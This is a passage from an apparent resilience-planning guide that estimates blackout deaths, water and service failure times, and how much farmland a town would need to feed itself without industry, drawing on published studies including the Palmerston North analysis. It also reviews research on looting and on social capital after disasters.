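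Evidence from the Iberian blackout of 28 April 2025 is less clear. Mainland Spain and Portugal lost power for around ten hours in mild weather, and officials counted eight deaths. Konstantinoudis and Riou (2026), in *Excess mortality attributable to the 2025 Iberian Peninsula blackout*, trained three models on daily deaths in 22 regions from 2010 to 2024 and used the one that predicted best to estimate how many people would have died without the blackout. They estimated 167 extra deaths in Spain over the day of the blackout and the next two, an increase of 2.4%, with a wide range of 28 to 300. An estimated 98 of the 167 were women aged 85 or over. They found no clear increase in Portugal.

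Spain's own mortality monitoring system gave a similar total. *Exploring all-cause mortality surveillance during the Iberian Peninsula power outage* (García-García, León-Gómez and colleagues, 2025) estimated 147 excess deaths over three days, with an interval from 35 fewer deaths than expected to 330 more. Of the 162 days compared, 11 had a larger three-day excess, so chance could explain the excess during the outage. The largest excess was among people aged 65 to 84, rather than among the very old.

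The increase in deaths in Spain is no longer visible over a full week. Konstantinoudis and Riou suggest that some very frail people died a few days earlier than they otherwise would have. They also point out that including ordinary days in the count hides a brief effect. The blackout probably killed more people in Spain than officials counted, but nobody can say with much confidence how many more. The blackout also stopped death notifications to the monitoring system for a few days, so a government relying on them during a longer outage would not know how many people were dying.

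Cold made the Texas outage of February 2021 far more dangerous. *Changing sensitivity to cold weather in Texas power demand* reports that about 12 million people lost power over five days and that water systems also broke down. State officials counted deaths using death certificates, surveillance forms and informal reports they could verify. Their final count was 246, including people who died of their injuries as late as June (Svitek, 2022).

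| Cause of death in the Texas count | Deaths |
|---|---|
| Hypothermia | 161 |
| Existing illness made worse | 25 |
| Road accidents | 22 |
| Carbon monoxide | 19 |
| Fire | 10 |
| Falls | 9 |

These figures, from the Insurance Journal (2022), cover the whole storm, and most of the 22 people killed on the roads might have died even with the power on. But such counts tend to miss deaths from disease. Svitek mentions that when the official toll was 151, BuzzFeed estimated the true number at between 600 and 750.

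Most of those who died of hypothermia in Texas were 60 or older. Many older people live in places that should have had backups, but 231 of 1,174 Texas nursing homes reported losing power or water. *Winter Storm Uri, Mortality, and Health Care Use of Nursing Home Residents* compared the change in deaths at these homes with the change at the others, and found that losing power or water was associated with a 0.13% higher mortality rate (0.03% to 0.23%). In Florida, nursing homes that lost power after Hurricane Irma had about 25% higher mortality in the first week than those that kept it, and about 10% higher over 30 days, according to *Association of Power Outage With Mortality and Hospitalizations*. But *Heat-related mortality and ambulance transport after a power outage* found little effect on mortality in the Tokyo area.

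These numbers are a poor basis for predicting deaths in a collapse. New York had over eight million people, so 90 deaths there correspond to about 0.2 in a town of 20,000. Multiplying that by 100 gives around 20 deaths for a 100-day outage, which is almost certainly far too low because New Yorkers never ran out of food or medicine. The studies are better evidence about which residents need help on the first night.

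### Oxygen, dialysis and insulin

For someone on a ventilator, an outage becomes an emergency when the battery runs down, perhaps soon after the power fails. An oxygen concentrator, which extracts oxygen from room air, also stops unless it has a battery. In *Effects of the August 2003 Blackout*, Prezant, Clair and colleagues studied emergency calls across New York and visits to one medical centre. They found a significant rise in respiratory and cardiac cases, which they attributed to failed respiratory devices.

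In New York, 7.6% of households include someone who uses electric medical equipment, and in some neighbourhoods the figure is nearly 17%. At the citywide rate, a town with 8,000 households would have about 600 such households. Not all of these users would be in immediate danger if the power failed, since a person who sometimes uses a nebuliser for asthma can often wait longer than a person on continuous oxygen. The NYC Health Department found that 70% of residents in such households had a torch and three days of food and water, against 56% of other residents. That is encouraging, but these supplies can't power medical equipment.

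Dialysis, which cleans the blood of people whose kidneys have failed, is harder to replace. Patients typically need three sessions a week at a centre with power, trained staff, and at least 120 litres of purified water per session. Storms have repeatedly interrupted treatment, including Hurricane Sandy in New York, and dialysis was one of the disrupted treatments behind the 25 Texas deaths from worsened illness. Patients in a town without a centre also need a usable road and fuel to reach one.

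People who use insulin have more time, because most types keep for about four weeks at room temperature. Running out is more urgent than losing refrigeration, since a person with type 1 diabetes can become fatally ill within days without insulin. Anderson told Reuters that New York's closed pharmacies could have been a serious problem for people with diabetes, although none of the death counts lists insulin users separately. In a short outage, the danger is that people can't get insulin because pharmacies are closed. If the outage lasts months, insulin production and refrigerated delivery could also stop, and no town can make up for that by sharing its stock.

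### How long 3,000 cubic metres of water would last

Suppose a town of 20,000 people has 3,000 cubic metres (three million litres) of water in its towers and reservoirs, and no power to pump more. It would have 150 litres for each resident.

Days of water = stored litres ÷ (residents × litres per person per day)

The water lasts one day at 150 litres a day, which is typical of homes with baths and flush toilets, and ten days at 15 litres a day, the minimum that aid agencies commonly aim for. Fifteen litres covers drinking, cooking and basic washing but leaves almost nothing for flushing toilets.

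The water lasts ten days only if rationing starts immediately. If residents use water normally for the first 12 hours, they use half the store, and the remaining 75 litres per person will last only five days on the ration. Leaks can also shorten the supply. If the pipes lose 300 cubic metres a day while under pressure, a tenth of the town's normal use, that equals the whole daily ration for 20,000 people, so the water would last five days instead of ten.

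The town can stop most of the leakage by closing the mains and handing out water at fixed points, but residents then have to carry it home. A family of four would need 60 litres a day, which weighs 60 kilograms. Carrying water from the nearest square is hard work, and close to impossible for an elderly couple on the eighth floor of a building without a working lift. The fire brigade also needs a share, particularly when people are using candles and cooking indoors on camping stoves. Setting aside 300 cubic metres for fires shortens the supply by a day.

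### Find the service that fails first

A service stops when it runs out of any one thing it needs, such as power, water, fuel or staff, so a town with ten days of water may not last ten days. For each need, a planner takes the day deliveries stop and adds the number of days the local stock will last. The service fails on the earliest of the resulting dates.

Suppose the town has a clinic with a dialysis unit. Grid power stops on day 0, but the clinic has enough diesel to generate electricity until day 4. Mains water stops at the end of day 1 if no one rations it, and the clinic's own tank lasts another half day. The clinic therefore closes after a day and a half with most of its diesel unused, and storing more diesel would not keep it open longer.

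The same method works for the rest of the town. Apart from the water store, the backups here are invented.

| Service | Local backup | Time until it fails with no rationing |
|---|---|---|
| Sewage pumping | Chambers that fill in 6 hours at normal flow | 6 hours |
| Mobile phones | Batteries at the masts | 6 hours |
| Home oxygen | Batteries and spare cylinders | 12 hours |
| Tap water | 3,000 cubic metres | 1 day |
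| Clinic | 4 days of diesel, half a day of water | 1.5 days |
| Food | Stocks in homes and shops | 7 days |

Phones and sewage fail first, but the limit for most residents is water, at one day. People can live without phones for a long time if the town has noticeboards and volunteers to carry messages. If rationing cuts water use to a tenth, about a tenth as much goes down the drains, and in dry weather the sewage chambers might take 60 hours to fill instead of six.

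If the town rations water from the first hour, the water lasts ten days, but most people run out of food after seven. Another water tank wouldn't help until the town had more food. If the town reserves enough water for the clinic, the first thing the clinic runs out of is diesel, on day 4. There may be thousands of litres more under the filling station, but the town can't get it to the generator without power for the pump or some other way to lift it.

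People on home oxygen still have only 12 hours. Someone has to bring them to the clinic within that time, and every concentrator plugged in there uses up the four days of diesel a little faster.

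## Calculate how many people local land can feed

A town that gets no deliveries will eventually have only the food that grows nearby. If infrastructure failed worldwide for a year, the number of residents who survived would depend heavily on how much of its own food the town could produce. *No Place to Hide?* (Jehn, Rössler and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 152 documents about what helps a place withstand a global catastrophe, and self-sufficiency in food was among the factors that came up most often.

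To estimate how many people local land can feed, a planner divides the area of suitable land within reach by the area needed to feed one person. The available land is easy to measure from aerial photographs. The area needed per person is much less certain, because today's yields depend on diesel, fertiliser and electric pumps.

### How far yields would fall without industry

*The Fragile State of Industrial Agriculture* (Moersdorf, Rivers and colleagues, 2023) estimates harvests of wheat, rice, corn and soybeans after a catastrophic global loss of infrastructure. These four crops provide 57% of the calories people eat. Because no such global loss has happened, the study compares places that use different amounts of industrial inputs today.

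The study divided the world's farmland into grid cells about nine kilometres across at the equator. For each cell, it recorded the yield of each crop and four farming inputs: nitrogen from fertiliser or manure, pesticides, the share of land irrigated, and whether farmers used machinery. No global map of farm machinery existed, so the study inferred its use from how farmers till the soil. It also included temperature, moisture and soil, so that a poor harvest caused by desert conditions would not be attributed to a lack of fertiliser.

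A regression finds the weight to give each input so that together they predict the yields as closely as possible. In simplified form, the equation for each crop is:

ln(expected yield) = b0 + b1 × nitrogen + b2 × pesticides + b3 × irrigated share + b4 × machinery + terms for climate and soil

The machinery variable is 1 where farmers use machinery and 0 where they don't. Moersdorf and colleagues used a generalised linear model with a gamma distribution, which suits yields because they can't be negative and a few are very high. The left side of the equation is a logarithm, so the effects multiply. If losing irrigation cut a yield by 40% and losing machinery cut it by 30%, the farmer would keep 0.6 × 0.7 = 42% of the harvest.

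They then replaced today's inputs with what farmers would have after the failure. In phase 1, the first year, tractors still run on fuel already in tanks. Powered irrigation stops, and farmers have only leftover fertiliser and pesticide, roughly a tenth of what they normally use. People slaughter most livestock for food, so there is also less manure. By phase 2, the fuel, fertiliser and pesticide are gone, and cattle pull the ploughs. Their manure is the only nitrogen farmers add. With one animal per five hectares, each producing about 40 kilograms of nitrogen a year, a hectare gets about 8 kilograms, while a modern wheat field often gets more than 100.

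| Crop | Fall in yield, phase 1 | Fall in yield, phase 2 | Fit of the model (ρ²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wheat | 37% | 48% | 0.36 |
| Corn | 30% | 48% | 0.47 |
| Rice | 32% | 35% | 0.40 |
| Soybeans | 15% | 42% | 0.32 |

The last column is McFadden's ρ², which compares the model with one that ignores all the inputs. It is not the percentage of variation explained, and statisticians regard 0.2 to 0.4 as an excellent fit. Moersdorf and colleagues calculated it from the 20% of cells they had not used to fit the model.

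These are world averages, and the losses are largest where farming is most industrial. In Africa, where many farmers use few of these inputs, yields fall by about 26% across the two phases. In North America and Oceania they fall by almost 48% in phase 2, and in parts of Central Europe by up to 75%.

The crops also depend on different inputs. Moersdorf and colleagues compared yields at the highest and lowest level of each input while holding the others constant. Corn yields fall most without irrigation (40%), and soybean yields fall most without machinery (36%). Nitrogen makes no significant difference to soybeans, because bacteria in their roots take it from the air. Wheat yields fall 45% without nitrogen and 39% without pesticides. For rice, the paper gives nitrogen's effect as 45% in one sentence and 18% in another, and the smaller figure is probably for corn. Rice yields appear to rise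 by more than 10% without pesticides, and Moersdorf and colleagues suspect that mismatched or uneven data is the cause. Farmers may also spray most where pests are worst, which would link heavy spraying to poor harvests even if spraying helps.

The rice result points to a weakness in the whole method, which compares different places instead of measuring what happens when one place loses its inputs. A Danish farmer whose tractor has just run out of diesel lacks the hoes, suitable seed and lifetime of practice of a farmer who has never owned a tractor, and may do much worse than the comparison suggests. The model leaves out seed supply, crop varieties, farmers' knowledge, tools, and the health and feed of draught animals. Moersdorf and colleagues expect that accounting for most of these would make the predicted losses larger. They are also less sure about places with very low yields, where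 the model sometimes predicted larger harvests after the catastrophe. They changed those predictions to no loss.

### What one city could grow

*Resilience to abrupt global catastrophic risks disrupting trade* (Boyd and Wilson, 2025) works out how Palmerston North, New Zealand, could feed itself if imports stopped. The city has 91,800 people, close to the world median for a city, and most of them live in houses with gardens. The study combines urban agriculture (growing food in the city's yards and open spaces) with near-urban agriculture on the farmland at its edge.

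Boyd and Wilson picked 96 house plots at random and outlined the open soil on Google Earth, leaving out roofs, paving and trees. They checked the results against street-level photographs. The average plot covered 739 square metres, of which only 150 were suitable for crops. Multiplying those 150 square metres by the city's 26,304 separate houses gave 394 hectares. They sampled parks, school grounds, golf courses and sports fields in the same way and added another 336 hectares, for a total of 730.

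The next step was to find the crops that would feed a person from the least land. Each person needed 8,686 kilojoules (about 2,080 kilocalories) and 81 grams of protein a day. Peas were best for the gardens and parks, at 292 square metres per person for a year. On the farmland outside, where machines and fertiliser raise yields, potatoes were best, at 156 square metres.

Residents need some of the garden space for paths, tools and compost. If they planted 75% of the 730 hectares with peas, they could feed 18,751 people, or 20.4% of the population. Planting half the space would feed 13.6%, and planting a quarter would feed 6.8%. The share planted affects the result much more than sampling error does. Using either end of the 95% confidence interval for the average plot would change the 20.4% only to about 19% or 22%.

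The other 73,049 people would need 1,140 hectares of potatoes. Farm machinery uses about 118 litres of diesel per hectare of potatoes, or 134,000 litres a year for the whole crop. Biodiesel from 110 hectares of canola (rapeseed) could replace it. The two crops would take up 1,250 hectares. Scimex's *Planting peas and potatoes could help feed Palmerston North in a catastrophe*, which carries the researchers' press release, describes this as a ring of land less than a kilometre wide.

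That is an encouragingly small area, but Boyd and Wilson assume that the city has lost its foreign trade and still has electricity and mains water. They also use today's yields, which depend on fertiliser, pesticides and commercial seed. Yields depend on skill too. In one detailed report, experienced permaculture growers needed only 113 square metres per person for Jerusalem artichokes and peas, without fertiliser or pesticide, but most residents would be beginners working a former lawn.

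### Combine the two estimates

Applying the yield losses to the Palmerston North calculation gives a rough idea of how much land the city would need without industry. This is an illustration that neither group of researchers made.

The calculation has to use wheat, because Moersdorf and colleagues did not model potatoes. In one of Boyd and Wilson's scenarios, farmers outside the city grow wheat and a few carrots, at 226 square metres per person, while residents grow sugar beet and spinach in gardens, which feed 17.3% of the population. Boyd and Wilson chose these crops to withstand the frosts of a nuclear winter, but they also calculated that 1,716 hectares would be needed outside the city under normal sunlight, which is the relevant figure after a cyberattack.

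Land needed = 1,716 hectares ÷ (1 − fall in yield)

If yields fall by 48%, each hectare produces 52% of what it did, so the city needs 1,716 ÷ 0.52 = 3,300 hectares. A 48% fall is a reasonable figure because it is the phase 2 average for wheat and is close to the phase 2 average for Oceania.

| Fall in yield outside the city | Farmland needed if gardens keep their yields | Width of a solid ring around the city | Farmland needed if gardens produce nothing |
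|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,716 ha | 0.7 km | 2,070 ha |
| 37% (wheat, phase 1) | 2,720 ha | 1.1 km | 3,290 ha |
| 48% (wheat, phase 2) | 3,300 ha | 1.3 km | 3,990 ha |
| 75% (worst industrial regions) | 6,860 ha | 2.4 km | 8,300 ha |

The second column is for unchanged urban yields, which is optimistic because a lawn needs a lot of compost before it grows much food. The last column is for a city with no gardens. It would need about a fifth more farmland, but this matters less than whether yields outside the city fall by 48% or 75%.

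Even 6,860 hectares is only about 17% of the area inside Palmerston North's official limits, which include a lot of countryside. Some of that land is too steep or wet to plough, and neighbouring towns may rely on some of it, but the city would probably have enough. A dense city of apartment blocks would need a much wider ring of farmland.

*The Contributions of Muscle and Machine Work to Land and Labor Productivity* (Steenwyk, Heun and colleagues, 2022) found that the world's cropland supplied about 1.7 million kilocalories of food per hectare a year from 1800 until around 1950, while people and animals still did most of the farm work. That would feed little more than two people per hectare, compared with 44 in Boyd and Wilson's estimate for wheat and carrots. At the historical rate, the people the gardens could not feed would need about 34,000 hectares, most of the land inside the city limits.

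A town that grew only wheat for people should do much better than the historical average, which includes poor soils and land that grew cotton or animal feed. But the estimate still depends heavily on the yield assumed before the collapse. Boyd and Wilson's figures imply around ten tonnes of wheat per hectare, so a 75% loss would still leave 2.5 tonnes, more than most farmers harvested before they had industrial inputs. A planner who wants a cautious figure should therefore allow for more than 6,860 hectares.

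### Labour, tools and seed

Palmerston North has plenty of people to harvest the wheat by hand. Historically, a practised reaper with a sickle cut roughly a tenth of a hectare a day. Ripe wheat must be cut soon, so assuming the harvest has to be finished within 20 days, it would take 1,650 reapers to cut 3,300 hectares and 3,430 to cut 6,860. If they were beginners, the city might need twice as many, and others would have to bind, cart and thresh the wheat, but these workers would still be a small part of the city's 91,800 people.

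The tools would be harder to find, because no modern city has thousands of sickles. *Expansion of cropland area in a nuclear winter scenario* (Monteiro, Hinge and colleagues) lists ploughs, harrows, hoes, scythes and sickles among the equipment that planners would have to count, make or adapt from existing machines. Moersdorf and colleagues assume that people can make and distribute such tools, and say that yields would fall further if they can't. Gardens have an advantage because many households already own a spade. If one person can dig 50 square metres of lawn in a day, 20,000 residents could turn over three-quarters of Palmerston North's gardens and parks in less than a week.

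At five hectares per animal, the city would also need 660 working cattle for 3,300 hectares, or about 1,370 for 6,860. A dairy region has far more cattle than that, but they have never pulled a plough. Residents would have to build harnesses, train the animals and learn to plough with them. Keeping a few tractors running on canola fuel would be easier if the city had a refinery and working machines.

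Seed has to be available before the first planting. Farmers commonly sow about 150 kilograms of wheat per hectare, so 3,300 hectares would take roughly 500 tonnes. Potatoes need less land but far more planting material, at two to three tonnes per hectare. The 1,140 hectares in Boyd and Wilson's plan would take around 2,800 tonnes of seed potatoes, which are harder to store than grain.

The city might not find this seed nearby. According to Our Land and Water (2024), a New Zealand research programme, the region around Palmerston North grows 7% of the country's grain and Canterbury grows 67%. Canterbury is on the other main island, and presumably has most of the grain machinery and experienced grain farmers. Other districts might also have little food to spare. Wilson, Payne and Boyd (2023) calculated in *Mathematical optimization of frost resistant crop production to ensure food supply* that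 New Zealand's current output of frost-resistant crops would fall 26% short of feeding its population, even without a nuclear winter.

Later plantings depend on the kind of seed farmers have. Most corn grows from hybrid seed, which breeders design for one very productive year, and seed saved from that crop may do poorly. Wheat seed is easier to save, but many modern varieties do best with plenty of fertiliser. Moersdorf and colleagues warn that without it these varieties are more likely to fail than traditional local ones, and that there may not be enough traditional seed to plant today's cropland.

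### Water and storage

Gardens need much more water than their owners drink. Boyd and Wilson say crops may need five litres per square metre a day. On the 548 hectares of gardens and parks in their plan, that comes to 27 million litres a day, or almost 300 litres for every resident, about 20 times the emergency ration of 15 litres.

Rain would supply much of this water in an ordinary year. Palmerston North gets about 1,000 millimetres a year, which averages 2.7 litres per square metre a day, but less may fall in the weeks when peas need it most. Without power for the pumps, residents would have to catch rain from roofs or carry water from a river, and could keep only some of the beds alive through a drought. A planner in a dry region should count only the land that residents can water by hand or gravity.

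A town that harvests once a year must also store a year of food. If the 75,930 people the gardens could not feed lived almost entirely on wheat, they would need about 17,000 tonnes right after the harvest. Wheat keeps for years if it stays dry and free of pests. Dried peas keep for at least six to twelve months, and growers can leave some potatoes in the ground. But Boyd and Wilson expect the town to dry and mill the wheat with electric machines. Without power, people would have to dry it in the field or over fires and grind it by hand or with a water wheel. If the weather was wet at harvest, the town could then lose much of its food even though the crop had grown well.

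### The wait for the first harvest

How long a town waits for its first crop depends on the month deliveries stop. Gardeners in Palmerston North, where spring starts in September, could sow peas that month and pick them around December. If deliveries stopped at the start of September, they would wait three or four months, provided they already had seed and could dig quickly. If deliveries stopped in March, they might wait nine or ten months for peas. Wheat sown in May would not ripen until January or February.

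Months without food = months until the first harvest − months of food within reach

Moersdorf and colleagues estimate that the world's food reserves would last four to seven months. A town with five months of food and ten months until harvest would run out halfway through. If it halved the ration from the first day, the food would last until the harvest, but each person would get only about 1,040 kilocalories a day. Few people could live on that for ten months, especially while doing heavy work such as digging up lawns. The town's own reserves may also differ greatly from the world average, since the grain could be stored in another country.

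Only food stores, livestock or crops already in the ground can fill the gap. If a cow provides 150 kilograms of meat at 2,000 kilocalories per kilogram, it supplies one person's calories for a little under five months. The town in this example would need about one cow per resident. That is conceivable in New Zealand, which has more cattle than people, but not in most other places. Keeping some cows for milk would stretch the supply if they ate grass rather than grain that people could eat.

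Fuel could run out before spring as well. Moersdorf and colleagues assume a full year of tractor diesel because world stocks exceed what farms use in a year. But New Zealand imports its fuel and has 21 days' worth of diesel at any time, according to the University of Otago. In the Scimex release, Boyd estimates that stockpiled fuel would last about 160 days in a prolonged catastrophe, presumably with rationing. After a failure on 1 March, it would run out in early August, a few weeks before the spring planting.

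Canola can't supply fuel in the first year because it takes a season to grow. The city would therefore have to set aside 134,000 litres of diesel at the start to plant and harvest its potatoes by tractor. That is only about four road tankers, and protecting it in the first week would be much easier than finding it in the sixth month.

### The optimistic case

Cole, Denkenberger and colleagues (2016) are much more hopeful. In *Feeding Everyone if Industry is Disabled*, they conclude that farming without industry could feed everyone on Earth, and that people could produce several times as much food as they need if they also extracted calories from crop residues, fished from sailing ships and expanded the planted area.

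Cole and colleagues estimate that farms would still meet 115% of human needs if yields fell by 60%, which is worse than any of the averages that Moersdorf and colleagues later calculated. They base the 60% on Japanese rice yields in 1870, which were about 40% below the world average for 2000, and American wheat yields in 1860, which were about 70% below it. There would be enough food because people would eat the crops that now go to livestock, pets and biofuel, and would halve the 35% of food that is now lost after harvest. Beans and other legumes would add nitrogen to the soil, along with human and animal waste. The world's 1.4 billion cattle could easily do the ploughing, since there would be one for every 1.2 hectares and preindustrial farmers managed with one for every 7.4.

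The first part of this argument applies to a town near farms that grow animal feed. If people eat the barley instead of giving it to pigs, they gain food without planting more land. The rest is harder to apply locally. Cole and colleagues calculate that North America would produce 5,500 kilocalories a day for each of its people and Europe only 1,300. Their main calculation evens this out by moving 440 million people between continents in wind-powered ships. A European town can't count on those ships or on American grain. Cole and colleagues think other foods would probably make such a move unnecessary, but they leave economics and politics for later work.

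Cole and colleagues acknowledge that most people don't know how to farm by hand, and that tools would take time to make. They expect these problems to be short-lived and suggest that stored food could help feed people in the meantime. By their own estimate, though, the world has about four months of stored food and Africa less than two, so problems that lasted one season would outlast the food. They also think that farmers would probably not have animal-drawn harvesting machines for several years.

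A town would also need more land to make up for storage losses. Boyd and Wilson leave waste out of their calculation. If Palmerston North lost 17.5% of its harvest, the rate Cole and colleagues get by halving today's losses, it would need 4,000 hectares instead of 3,300.

Newer work on draught animals is less hopeful. In *Cropland expansion in a nuclear winter with loss of industry*, Monteiro, Hinge and colleagues (2025) modelled farmers growing winter wheat with working animals and no fertiliser. They found that the animals would eat 25% of the wheat produced over seven years. The harvest would eventually be large enough to meet 80% of the world's calorie needs, but with the animals to feed and no trade, it would meet only 30%. These percentages don't apply to Palmerston North after a cyberattack, because the cold of a nuclear winter would reduce both harvests and pasture growth. But the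 city's working cattle would still need feed. If they ate a quarter of its wheat, the city would need 4,400 hectares instead of 3,300.

Denkenberger is an author of all three papers on farming without industry, so the lower figures come from the same line of research, not from its critics. The 2016 paper is about what is technically possible for the world as a whole. It gives good reason to think that people could farm enough food without industry once they had the tools, seed and practice, but much less reason to think that a particular town would get through the first year.

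### Repeat the calculation for any town

A town can repeat the Palmerston North calculation in a few days with aerial photographs and a spreadsheet:

1. Count the residents and decide how many calories and how much protein each one needs.
2. Pick about 100 house plots at random. Outline only the open soil, check some of the plots on foot, and multiply the average by the number of houses. Do the same for parks and playing fields.
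3. Look up local yields and work out how many square metres of each crop would feed one person for a year. Choose crops that people can actually get seed for and store.
4. Divide the garden area that residents would plant by the square metres per person. This gives the number of people whom the gardens could feed.
5. Multiply the remaining residents by the farmland each one needs, then divide by one minus the expected fall in yield. Try several falls, such as 0%, 48% and 75%.
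6. Add land for seed, animal feed, fuel and storage losses.
7. Compare the result with the farmland that the town could reach, and then with its tools, seed, water, storage and food until the first harvest.

Suppose a town of 20,000 people has 5,000 houses with 150 square metres of usable soil each, and 60 hectares of open space. That makes 135 hectares, and peas on three-quarters of it would feed about 3,470 people. The other 16,530 would each need 226 square metres of wheat and carrots at normal yields, or about 374 hectares in total. They would need about 720 hectares if yields fell by 48%, and 1,500 if they fell by 75%. The town should replace Boyd and Wilson's yields with its own, and assume a smaller percentage fall if its farmers already use little fertiliser or machinery.

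The last step often changes the answer. If the town has 1,500 hectares of good farmland but only enough seed for 300, it can plant only 300 in the first year.

A common error is to count vegetables instead of calories. A garden of lettuces can produce a lot of food by weight but too few calories to live on. Boyd and Wilson cite Saha and Eckelman's 2017 estimate that Boston could grow enough fresh fruit and vegetables for about a million people, 50% more than its population. That estimate covers only the recommended intake of fruit and vegetables, which provides a small part of the calories in a normal diet. The bread, rice, oil and meat would still have to come from elsewhere.

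Counting paved land is just as misleading. Some planners subtract only the house from a plot and treat the rest as garden, although much of it may be driveway, patio or trees. If Boyd and Wilson had subtracted only a 200-square-metre house from Palmerston North's average plot, they would have counted 539 square metres for crops instead of 150. The city's gardens and parks would then have appeared to feed 49% of its people instead of 20%, an overestimate of about 26,000 people.

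## Judge whether residents will help each other

The food calculation for Palmerston North counts every garden, farm and store as one supply. But thousands of households control the gardens, and those with peas to spare would have to give some to people in flats. Water rationing also depends on cooperation, because nobody can check whether each family keeps to 15 litres a day. And a neighbour may have only 12 hours to notice that someone on home oxygen needs help and get them to the clinic.

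Since the early 1950s, sociologists have studied how people treat one another in disasters. Their evidence suggests that residents will help each other in the first days of a failure, but little of it covers the fourth month.

### Panic and looting

The first researchers to do fieldwork after disasters looked for the behaviour most people expected, but found little or no evidence that people typically panic, loot, wait passively for rescue or abandon their jobs, according to *Conventional Beliefs and Counterintuitive Realities* (2008). The sociologists Enrico Quarantelli and Russell Dynes continued this work at the Disaster Research Center, which they helped to found in 1963. Their *Images of Disaster Behavior* (1971) already called such beliefs myths.

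The centre sent small teams to disasters, often within a day or two. They interviewed residents, police and relief workers, watched organisations at work, and collected logs and reports. They could then compare a rumour of looting with what shopkeepers had seen and what the police had recorded. But the teams usually missed the first hours, and few people admit to stealing. The research also comes mostly from rich countries. *Some Legal and Criminal Implications of Research Findings* (Quarantelli, 1988) describes a network of dozens of scientists in the United States, Canada, Japan and parts of Western Europe.

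Looting after disasters is much rarer than stories about it. Quarantelli (1994) reports in *Looting and Antisocial Behavior in Disasters* that surveys typically find 70% to 90% of people in a disaster area have heard such stories, but often there seems to have been no looting at all. The few looters usually come from elsewhere, act alone and take things of little value. Some have belonged to the security forces brought in to keep order. Overall crime usually falls below its everyday level, and Quarantelli doubts that lax policing could explain a drop in so many kinds of crime at once.

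In the American riots of the late 1960s, unlike in most disasters, local people looted openly, in groups and with their neighbours' support. Quarantelli names one disaster that led to such looting, Hurricane Hugo on the Caribbean island of St Croix in 1989, and attributes it to a very unusual combination of social conditions. He also warns that where theft is already common and few people condemn it, it will probably stay common after a disaster.

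His reassurance applies only to the emergency itself. During recovery, people sometimes make false damage claims and steal relief supplies on a large scale, and a months-long national outage would last far longer than most of the emergencies he studied.

### When officials expect disorder

Officials who expect a mob can do harm even if none appears. Auf der Heide warns in *Common Misconceptions about Disasters* that disaster plans based on false beliefs about panic and looting can make the response worse. Rebecca Solnit popularised this argument in *A Paradise Built in Hell* (2009). She describes survivors who set up kitchens and rescue parties among strangers, and officials who treated those survivors as a threat. After the 1906 San Francisco earthquake, the mayor authorised police and soldiers to kill looters. After Hurricane Katrina in 2005, the mayor of New Orleans ordered police to switch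 from search and rescue to stopping looters while people were still waiting on roofs.

These beliefs have persisted despite much contrary evidence. *Disaster Beliefs and Institutional Interests* (2003) describes how they regained support after the attacks of 11 September 2001, even though people in the World Trade Center had not behaved that way. Residents can hold them too. People told the designers of *Changing the culture of disaster*, an online preparedness project, that they worried about looting when they left their homes. In a winter blackout, someone with that worry might stay in a freezing house even when the town has a heated hall.

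Solnit chose cases that suit her argument, and they don't show that a town could manage without police. A fuel depot may well need a guard. But a mayor who hears reports of looting should send someone to check before taking rescuers off their work.

### New York's three blackouts

New York had major blackouts in 1965, 1977 and 2003, but only the one in 1977 led to widespread looting. On the night of 13 July that year, looters damaged about 1,600 shops, firefighters dealt with more than 1,000 fires, and police arrested nearly 3,800 people. The city stayed calm in 1965, and there was little looting in 2003, although that blackout lasted roughly as long as the one in 1977.

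So darkness alone can't explain what happened in 1977. The city was in a financial crisis, many young people had no work, and the weather was very hot. The power also failed after 9 p.m., when most shops had closed. In 1965 and 2003 it failed in the late afternoon, when many shopkeepers were still there to lock up or stand guard. Three blackouts are too few to show which of these differences mattered most.

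The looting in 1977 looked like a riot in Quarantelli's sense, because local people did it openly and in groups. It began within hours, before the blackout could have made anyone hungry. A town with high unemployment and bad relations between residents and police should therefore plan for looting on the first night as well as in the fourth month. It could ask shopkeepers to stay at their shops, and announce when and where food will be on sale in the morning.

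### Three kinds of social capital

Social capital is the trust and ties among neighbours, between groups, and between residents and people in authority. The political scientist Daniel Aldrich had lived in New Orleans for six weeks when Hurricane Katrina flooded his house, and he began studying social capital afterwards. In an interview with Heinberg, *Social capital and community resilience* (2026), he says that friends, acquaintances and strangers helped his family long before the government did.

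Researchers use the term "bonding ties" for ties among similar people, such as relatives or close friends. Bridging ties connect people of different ethnic, religious or income groups. Linking ties connect residents to people with power, such as a councillor or the manager of a utility. A family can have many ties of one kind and few of another. Recent immigrants on a close-knit street may look after their sick neighbours well but know nobody who can get the water company to respond.

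*Social Capital in Post Disaster Recovery* (Aldrich, 2012) describes three ways social ties help. People with strong ties to a place are more likely to return and speak up for it. They can borrow tools, fuel or a bed when shops and government offices are closed. They also find it easier to deal with free-riding, where everyone benefits from a shared task, such as a night patrol, but each person would rather leave it to others. After Katrina, one New Orleans neighbourhood needed 500 signatures before the utility would restore its power, and residents collected more than 1,000 in a day.

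### Kobe and Tohoku

The earthquake that struck Kobe, Japan, in January 1995 killed more than 6,400 people and started many fires. Aldrich describes how the researcher Etsuko Yasui compared two neighbourhoods, Mano and Mikura, which both had narrow streets, old wooden houses and an ageing population. Mano's residents had campaigned together for decades, at first against pollution. When the hydrants lost pressure, they formed a line and passed buckets of water. In Mikura, which had little history of activism, residents watched their homes burn. Activism may not fully explain the difference, because a local factory's fire brigade also helped in Mano and the neighbourhoods may have differed in other ways.

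Aldrich (2011), in *The power of people*, used repeated population figures to test which of Kobe's nine wards regained their residents after the earthquake. He allowed for damage, population density, economic conditions and inequality, and found that social capital was the strongest predictor. But nine wards are a small sample, and the study measured whether people came back, not whether they survived. In a separate study of Kobe, Shimada (2014) found that both bonding and bridging ties mattered for employment after the earthquake.

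Rescue efforts can also break ties between residents. In Kobe, officials hurried many older survivors into permanent housing away from their friends, and more than 240 people died alone in their new flats. A town that moves residents into a few heated buildings should try to move neighbours together.

The tsunami that hit Japan's Tohoku region on 11 March 2011 gives better evidence about survival. The first wave came about 40 minutes after the earthquake, and survival often depended on getting uphill in time. Some older residents escaped because a neighbour came to the door. *The physical and social determinants of mortality in the 3.11 tsunami* (Aldrich and Sawada, 2015) found that death rates across the region's municipalities ranged from zero to 10%. Places with more social capital had fewer deaths, although the study used low crime rates as a proxy for social capital.

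Ye and Aldrich (2019), in *Substitute or Complement*, repeated the test on 561 flooded neighbourhoods with an average of 1,364 residents. They built an index of social capital from the number of cultural centres, public facilities (such as libraries and gyms) and nonprofit organisations per 1,000 people. They used regression to estimate how deaths varied with the index, allowing for wave height, seawalls, distance to high ground, age and other differences.

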